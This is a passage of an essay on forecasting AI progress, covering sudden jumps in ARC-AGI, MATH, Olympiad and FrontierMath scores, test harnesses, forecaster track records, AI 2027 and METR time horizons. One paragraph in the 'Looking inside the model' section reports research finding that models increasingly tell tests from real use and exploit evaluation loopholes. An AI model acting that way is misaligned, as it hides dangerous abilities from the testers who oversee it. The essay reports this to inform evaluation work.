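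The limit held well on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of newer models below it stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the limit. Mathematics was also one of the areas where models straight out of pre-training scored far below what later training could achieve. Zhang and colleagues tested the limit only at amounts of computing power that earlier models had already used, so the four good results are not evidence that anyone can predict how much larger models will perform.

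### The argument from animal breeding

Perhaps developers don't need to understand what training produces. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen discusses AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that things that grow tend to succeed unless something stops them. Animal breeders, for instance, get the results they want by choosing which animals to mate, while understanding little of what goes on inside them. If this also works for neural networks, developers could reach AGI by training and selecting them, without a theory of intelligence.

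Benson-Tilsen agrees that people can make something that does a particular task without understanding it. But he thinks breeding is a poor comparison for AGI, because breeders choose from material that is already highly optimised. Every lamb is born with working lungs, eyes and instincts, which the breeder only has to adjust, whereas AI developers rely on circuits that training has to produce from scratch. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if developers were altering and recombining emulations of whole human brains.

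This reply is strongest against the idea that training from random weights will lead to AGI by default. But language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of human thought. Benson-Tilsen could answer that the writing contains the results of thinking and not the ability to think, and he does believe that a language model's concepts are mostly "in the data". Developers also increasingly work on models that are already capable, which is closer to breeding. Whether that is close enough depends on how much of a general intelligence those models already contain, which nobody knows.

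Even if breeding is a good comparison for making AGI, that doesn't make AGI predictable. Breeders forecast the gain in the next generation by multiplying the parents' advantage over the average by the heritability of the trait. If the chosen parents have an advantage of 1,000 litres of milk a year and heritability is 0.3, their daughters should produce about 300 litres more than average. Breeders don't need to know which genes are involved, because they can measure heritability in earlier generations. But this rule only covers traits that the animals already have, so it can't predict when a herd will develop an ability that none of its members has to any degree. OpenAI's method for predicting performance on HumanEval has much the same limit.

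### Looking inside the model

A test score doesn't show whether a system used a narrow method, but researchers might find out by examining the mechanisms inside it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Examining a model's internal mechanisms would also help with this newer problem.

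The 2026 experiments on precursors and attention patterns examined the internals of small models, but only for simple abilities the researchers had chosen beforehand.

Patel and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the mechanism. They give a model an expert's solution and record the probabilities it assigns at each token, including how highly it ranks the expert's next token. A model that can't solve the problem itself may still give high probability to the crucial steps when it reaches them in the expert's solution, so researchers can distinguish models that would all score near zero.

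They calculated 80 measures of this kind and combined them into a single ranking. On benchmarks they hadn't used to choose the combination, its correlation with the real ranking averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss. In a separate experiment, they used early stages of training to forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computing power, with about half the error of existing methods.

These results are useful, but the method uses the model's output probabilities and doesn't reveal how the model works. A model could still get a high score by using a narrow approach. The researchers also needed solutions to the problems and real scores on other benchmarks. They suggest that experts working with AI could write the solutions for drug discovery or theorem proving, but nobody can write one for a research problem that is still unsolved.

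Better tools for examining models would not remove the need for a theory of which mechanisms AGI requires.

An internal test also can't begin until training starts. A developer who found a warning sign partway through could stop the run or withhold the model. But training takes weeks or months, so the warning would probably come too late for anyone who needed years to prepare.

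## The ARC-AGI puzzles and why their scores jumped

Chess and the Winograd schemas failed as tests of general intelligence because systems mastered them by narrow methods. The AI researcher François Chollet tried to design a test that would rule such methods out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can make a system as skilled at the task as they like. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, and published a set of puzzles to measure this, now known as ARC-AGI-1.

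ARC Prize, a non-profit co-founded by ARC-AGI's creator, François Chollet, has released two harder versions of the original test. On all three versions, language models scored close to zero at first and later made most of their gains within months.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

A typical puzzle shows between two and five pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an easy puzzle, the coloured shapes might all drop to the bottom. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers shouldn't help. The puzzles require only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and no language or facts about the world.

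In ARC-AGI-2, several rules can apply at once. In one puzzle, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into matching holes. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested the puzzles on about 400 members of the public, and each puzzle in the sets used for scoring was solved by at least two people. People failed about a third of the test grids they attempted, so a typical person wouldn't score 100%.

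ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out both the controls and the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score for each level is based on the number of moves a typical successful human tester needed, divided by the number the AI needed. This ratio is squared, so an AI that takes 100 moves on a level that took the human 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level makes up one fifteenth of the score and the last makes up a third.

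A model that finishes only the first level of every game, and needs four times as many moves as the human, scores about 0.4%. A model that finishes every level with 10% more moves than the human scores about 83%. Like all-or-nothing scoring, this rule hides early progress and makes the later rise look more sudden.

| Version | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | 20% |
| | Early 2024 | about 34% |
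| | 2024 competition | 55.5% |
| | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| | February 2026 | 84.6% |
| | September 2026 | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Two systems in the table scored higher under other conditions. The December 2024 system did better with far more computing power, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored above 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with different software around it. Astra also scored the 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a figure that comes from OpenAI's own table.

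The 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 came from a preview of OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls the result a "step-function increase", because GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. The increase looks smaller if other kinds of system are included. The 2020 winner used brute force, trying large numbers of short programs until one fitted the examples. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, so narrow methods could already solve almost half of them.

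### What a row of zeros could show

In April 2025 someone predicted on an online forum that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. As part of the argument, the post listed the scores of seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, on ARC-AGI-2, which was then a few weeks old. All the scores were 0.0%. Readers disputed some of the figures, but the true scores were certainly very low.

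The zeros were good evidence that none of these models was an AGI, since an AGI should be able to solve puzzles that ordinary people solve in a few minutes. But they couldn't show how far off AGI was, or even how far off a good score was. GPT-2 and GPT-4.5 had much the same score, although GPT-4.5 was far more capable. This is called a floor effect, and it happens when a test is too hard to distinguish a model that is nearly good enough from one that is hopeless. Saturation is the same problem at the top of the scale, where a test is too easy to distinguish between strong models.

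Differences between models that were clear on the older puzzles barely showed on the new ones. In May 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and o3 scored 53.0%, but on ARC-AGI-2 they scored 0.9% and 3.0%. The gap on ARC-AGI-2 meant little, because 3.0% is fewer than four of the 120 puzzles. A brute-force program from 2020 scored 1.6%, higher than Claude 3.7. Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful.

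ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so AI scores on a new version will start near zero whether developers need one more idea to solve it or many.

One reader replied that models might jump to very high scores on the puzzles within a generation or two. Ten months after the original post, the best score was 84.6%. The author had hoped that AI would solve ARC-AGI-2 within a few years, and had said that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system was AGI. The prediction about 2030 may still be right, but the scores of zero gave it very little support.

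### How steady progress can produce a jump

A score can rise suddenly even if ability rises at a constant rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate a model's score to its ability with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the score is 50%. The number *a* sets how sharply the score responds to ability. It is large when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a model then becomes able to do most of them at about the same time. Plotted against ability, the score forms an S-shaped curve. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, uses the same approach.)

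Suppose a ten-point gain in ability raises the score from 10% to 90%, which makes *a* about 0.44. If ability rises by 15 points a year, that gain takes eight months.

| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0.02% |
| 4 | −15 | 0.1% |
| 8 | −10 | 1.2% |
| 12 | −5 | 10% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 90% |
| 24 | 10 | 99% |

Ability grows by five points from each row to the next. The score reaches 90% one year after month 8, but at month 8 it is still only 1.2%, so an observer could easily assume that a good score is many years away.

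Knowing the formula wouldn't necessarily help that observer. If *a* were 0.1 instead of 0.44, a score of 1.2% would mean 50% was almost three years away instead of eight months. Nobody can estimate *a* or *D* well until some models start to succeed. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly all the scores on them are still low.

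After a jump, the formula has the opposite weakness, because a large enough *a* will fit almost any rise. On the invented curve, a rise from 3.0% to 84.6% takes about nine and a half months. The same rise took nine months on ARC-AGI-2, so steady progress could account for it. A rise from 0.50% to 62.7% takes more than ten months on the invented curve, but it took less than six on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 may have a steeper curve, which its scoring rule makes likely, or something besides steady progress may have been involved.

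### New methods, and a famous test

A change in method explains o3's result better than steady progress does. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers increased the scale of language models more than 10,000-fold, but the models hardly improved on ARC-AGI-1. Earlier models answered straight away, while o3 first generated a long series of reasoning steps. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible lines of reasoning, but OpenAI hadn't explained how it worked.

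Other teams made progress at about the same time with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. Both methods let a system adapt to a puzzle while working on it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest language models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they couldn't adapt in this way. This is good evidence that model size alone didn't cause the jump.

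Using 172 times as much computing power also raised o3's score from 75.7% to 87.5%, at a cost of more than $4,500 per puzzle.

By then many people were trying to beat the test. The first competition, in 2020, offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams. The 2024 competition offered more than $1 million and attracted 1,430. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025.

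OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes these puzzles for training, but o3 had still seen the format before the test. ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training for comparison. The o3 that OpenAI later released was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting.

A developer can also prepare a model for the hidden puzzles without seeing them. The model invents similar puzzles, solves them and checks the answers, and the developer trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few of the hidden puzzles will be very different from those the model has practised on. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it.

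Chollet and colleagues' evidence is a piece of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. It had clearly learned from ARC-AGI data. This doesn't show that Google trained it specifically for the test, because the original public puzzles have been available since 2019. They say they can't measure how much such exposure raised the scores.

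The timing of releases also makes progress look more abrupt. Someone who followed only OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3 would have seen 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and then 62.7% for Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% between the two.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

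Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had found a similar effect. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew too long. The model had a record of its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support it.

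People don't forget their plans between moves, so the extra memory seems a fair allowance. Earlier low scores, then, partly measured forgetting. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Scores can therefore jump without a new model, and a forecaster who looks only at the models will miss this.

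A harness can also help with some games and not others. One built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. This is less of a concern for the Provider Adapter, because it uses general features that OpenAI offers to any developer. Even so, the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is Astra's 62.7%, not the 99.9% that TNW admits it used in its own launch coverage.

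ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had wrongly expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. It said when it launched the games that beating them wouldn't prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard.

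In 2024 Chollet suggested a different sign of AGI, which is that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That may be a good definition of AGI, but it is a poor advance warning, because AGI will already exist by then.

### General progress or preparation?

Models that had only practised for the test should do worse when the questions change. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested this in *PotARCin* with five models from early 2026, using the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge which examples obeyed it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

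The three strongest models solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. When a puzzle counted only if the model passed all five extra tests, the five models' scores were 25 to 52 percentage points lower. Some models wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke that rule when answering another question. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44% of the time if the results were independent. The researchers also ran most models at low reasoning effort, and thought the new puzzles were probably harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. They didn't give the five tests to a comparison group of people, who might also have failed some of them. The results are good evidence that a correct grid doesn't guarantee a flexible grasp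 of the rule, but they don't show how much of the rise in scores came from preparation.

ARC-AGI-3 gives better evidence of general progress. ARC Prize tested Astra on hidden games designed to be unlike the public ones, and Astra learned nearly all of them in fewer moves than people needed. Practice on similar games could have helped, but a model probably couldn't do this without being good at working out unfamiliar rules.

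That ability may still be fairly narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. TNW reports that Astra scored the same as the model it replaced on a broad index of tests from the company Artificial Analysis, doing better on some tasks and worse on others. The company replaced that version with a harder one the next day, so the tie is weak evidence that Astra was no more capable overall. But a jump from 7.8% to 62.7% on one benchmark doesn't mean a similar jump in everything else.

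ARC Prize claims that its puzzles gave early warning of one advance. It says that in late 2024 ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to pinpoint the arrival of models that could reason about new problems, and that this ability later made AI coding tools widely useful. The claim is plausible, but ARC Prize runs the test, and one case is too few to tell how often a jump on such puzzles comes before wider progress.

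## Forecasts of AI results in mathematics

Several people wrote down probabilities and dates for AI results in mathematics beforehand, so anyone can compare their forecasts with what happened. Such records are useful because a jump in scores can easily seem predictable in hindsight.

### 12.7% expected, 50.3% achieved

MATH is a benchmark of problems from mathematics contests, and a model has to produce each answer itself instead of choosing from a list. In August 2021 the best AI score was 6.9%. That month Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the benchmark, set up a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each score, and more accurate forecasters won more money.

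The forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the actual score was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their predictions. They had expected just over 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected such rapid progress.

The Google model that scored 50.3% was released on the day the question closed. If it had been released a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate, so the size of the error was partly due to luck. The forecasters' date for reaching 50% would still have been wrong by about three years.

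Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. It gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026. This was evidence against a possibility Steinhardt had considered, that the other forecasters hadn't tried very hard.

A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested that the forecasters had overlooked how few methods researchers had tried on MATH at the time, which made the low scores weak evidence of what other methods could do. On another benchmark, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. The commenter thought that even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, but acknowledged making this judgment in hindsight.

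The forecasters erred in both directions. Scores on MMLU rose faster than they expected, to 68% instead of 57.1%, but progress on recognising images altered to fool the network was slower than they expected. The following year, forecasters on Metaculus overestimated progress on MATH itself. Their median forecast for 2023 in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, and the result was 69.6%. They may have overcorrected after the surprise of 2022.

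### Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two sessions. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet on it because they disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement to a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson defended the gradual view against Yudkowsky. Christiano thought the world economy might well double within four years before anything more drastic happened, which Yudkowsky considered much less likely.

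Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had trouble finding a disagreement that would be settled soon, but they found one in November 2021. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

Christiano explains his reasoning in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He had looked up past problems and medal thresholds, and the hardest problems seemed very hard for machines. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years at 4%. Gold seemed more likely because contestants can sometimes win it by solving only four of the six problems, and some problems are nearly mechanical. He expected a program could solve most of the geometry by brute force, and it would have four chances at an easy set of problems. Yudkowsky had spent less time on the question.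 He thought the future of AI is hard to predict, and that this is a reason to give surprising results more probability.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) and experts in relevant fields. One question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to the outcome that occurred, and experts gave 8.6%. The tournament ran from June to October, so the 50.3% score on MATH was public for most of it.

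In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked under the same conditions as human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet or other tools, and proofs written in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and failed on the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule. Google also reported a gold that month. One reader doubted that OpenAI's result met the terms of the bet, but Christiano confirmed that the event had happened.

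Much of the discussion in 2022 was about special-purpose programs. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, worked out how many points a geometry solver and an equation solver could score together. But OpenAI's model was a general language model. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company had not relied on "narrow, task-specific methodology". This is OpenAI's own account of a model that outsiders couldn't examine. If it is accurate, the result is better evidence of general ability than the lucky brute-force win Christiano had allowed for would have been.

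### Scoring a probability

All of these forecasters thought gold unlikely, and AI won it, but they were not all equally wrong. The Brier score measures a forecast's error, here as the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The error can also be measured as surprise, in bits. An event given a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise when it happens, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit.

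| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score after gold | Brier score had there been no gold | Surprise at gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 | 3.6 bits |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 | 2.6 bits |

The comparison between the bet and the tournament is rough because the terms and dates of their questions differed a little. The two measures penalize overconfidence differently. The superforecasters' Brier score was only slightly worse than Christiano's, but the result was nearly two bits more surprising to them because they had thought gold less than a third as likely as he did.

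Both measures reward people for saying what they believe. Someone who believes an event has an 8% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.074 if they say 8%, 0.080 if they say 0% to sound decisive, and 0.25 if they say 50% to be safe.

Christiano said beforehand that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, since he had given the event twice the probability. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would then trust Yudkowsky two to one. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. He later added that it would be reasonable to update less than this, as neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

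The gold-medal result doesn't refute Christiano's 8% forecast. Someone who correctly gives 8% to each of ten unrelated events has a 57% chance of seeing at least one happen. The same reasoning applies to forecasts that AI will advance quickly. In *AI #194*, the blogger Zvi expects people to call anyone who warned of drastic change in 2027 discredited if the year passes quietly. He thinks those who gave the warning should lose about as much credibility as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, when Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance and others put Clinton at 99%.

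It takes many forecasts to judge whether someone's probabilities are accurate. The institute's tournament had four questions about AI benchmarks and the Olympiad, and the results weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once. Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%, but they made something closer to one large mistake, underestimating language models, than four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes independence, gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts.

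They weren't bad forecasters in general. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which included ones on energy and weapons. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

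The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions and their views about the risks of the coming decades. So we can't yet use a good record on short-term questions to decide which long-term forecasts to believe.

### Gradual or sudden?

Before the result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very fast transition from 30% to 50%. By his own estimates, then, the outcome was evidence for Yudkowsky's side.

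He also gave reasons not to make too much of it. His expectation of gradual progress applied mostly to fields in which many people compete and a lot of money is at stake, and proving theorems by computer wasn't one of them in 2021. The field had hardly any trend to extrapolate. A neglected field can jump when a large company takes it up, even if the economy as a whole progresses steadily.

The gold also looks less sudden given that an AI system had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024. OpenAI's announcement places the Olympiad last in a series of tests ordered by how long a problem takes the best humans: about 0.1 minutes for a set of school word problems, 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for a harder American contest and 100 minutes for the Olympiad. But OpenAI drew up the series after the result. Nobody in the 2021 exchange was extrapolating from it, and they had little reason to when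 the score on MATH was 6.9%.

By the time the bet was settled, one reader had lost track of which models of AI progress had produced the disagreement. This is a common problem with such bets. Two people with very different pictures of the future may disagree only slightly about what will happen in the next four years, so the result changes nobody's views much.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Olympiad problems require a lot of ingenuity but only school mathematics. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, has much harder problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. The best score was 48% in May 2026, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

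The last figure comes from a different set of problems. Tier 4 began with 50, but in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43, as part of a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can lower scores. If a fifth of the official answers on a test were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score 80%. Some of the rise after May may therefore be due to the corrections, and the scores don't show how much. But the final result is clearly near the maximum, because 97.6% on 43 problems is about one problem short of full marks, and Astra went on to solve the last one that no AI had solved before.

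Forecasters did well on an earlier version of this benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey from before Tier 4 existed, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40% at the end of 2025. The result was 40.7%, up from a best score of 2.0% at the time of the forecast, or 24% counting OpenAI's new o3 model. In the same survey, forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (forecast 88%, result 80.9%), and underestimated the score on a set of hacking tasks (forecast 62%, result 82%).

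### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, with many numbers, how AI might automate coding and then develop into superintelligence during 2027. The scenario can't be given a Brier score because it is a single story without probabilities. The AI Futures Project graded it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario.

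AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation was also behind the prediction, but its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

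The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged first within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which they consider less informative.

The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends at 33 months. At 65% of that speed, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors delayed these dates by up to another year because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

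Critics thought 65% was generous. Second Thoughts points out that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of the predicted amount, and that the overall figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. The AI Futures Project replied that it had set the starting point too high. It wrote the scenario before METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

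In November 2026, the same measure seemed to overtake the scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But on this estimate, people who had been too optimistic about 2025 were too pessimistic about 2026, so it would be a mistake to correct their next forecast by assuming that they always err in the same direction.

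### After AI passed the tests

Observers still disagreed about whether AGI was near after AI passed the mathematics tests. The AI Futures Project moved its expected dates later during 2025, the year of the Olympiad gold. Many people moved their dates earlier in November 2026. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi attributes this to METR's report on research speed and complains that they should have done so months before. Forecasts still differed afterwards. In a discussion that Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

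One reason for the disagreement is that skill at mathematics hasn't brought equal skill at everything else. In Epoch's figures, the abilities rise together to some extent. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Anthropic's Claude models have been better at software and worse at mathematics than their overall level would suggest, but for two models from 2026 the gap in mathematics was under one point on Epoch's scale. The differences are larger in work outside benchmarks. Zvi notes that Astra, which has a nearly perfect score on Tier 4, underperforms on AI safety research.

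The ease of checking an answer probably explains part of this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can manage software tasks about 20 times longer than those in METR's tests when the results can be checked with little effort or expense. The author had expected a factor of about 4. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, AI can manage only those a half to a third as long as in METR's tests. Developers can train a model on millions of problems that a computer marks, and a computer can also mark FrontierMath's answers. But an Olympiad proof runs to several pages and takes an expert to mark, so the 2025 gold suggests that easy checking isn't the whole explanation.

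Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that AI's ability to do real research is falling further behind what the benchmarks predict. If he is right, a forecaster could predict every mathematics score correctly and still expect AGI too soon.

Forecasts about research mathematics are also harder to settle than forecasts about contest problems. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its author's January 2026 prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When AI systems began proving dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that she had clearly been wrong, then looked again and found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed. Epoch's Greg Burnham thinks that the makers of new benchmarks will have to give up at least one convenience: text-only tasks,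 short tasks, easy marking, or human experts who still outperform the AI.

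## Task length and combined scores as steady trends

Forecasters who think AI progress is predictable mostly accept that scores on single benchmarks jump. They prefer measures that combine tasks ranging from trivial to very hard. Some of these tasks are always near the limit of what current models can do, so the measure can rise steadily for years.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

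### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures task length. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

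METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)ᵏ

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. If *h* is one hour and *k* is 1, the model has a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task, 20% for a four-hour task and 80% for a 15-minute task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may have had a similar ratio. Its 80% horizon was four hours on a chart that Naam reproduces, and METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

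The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can keep working. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

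METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human times are for newcomers to a project, such as freelance contractors, who would take longer than someone who already knew it.

### A doubling every three to seven months

The horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years after GPT-4.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
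|---|---|---|---|
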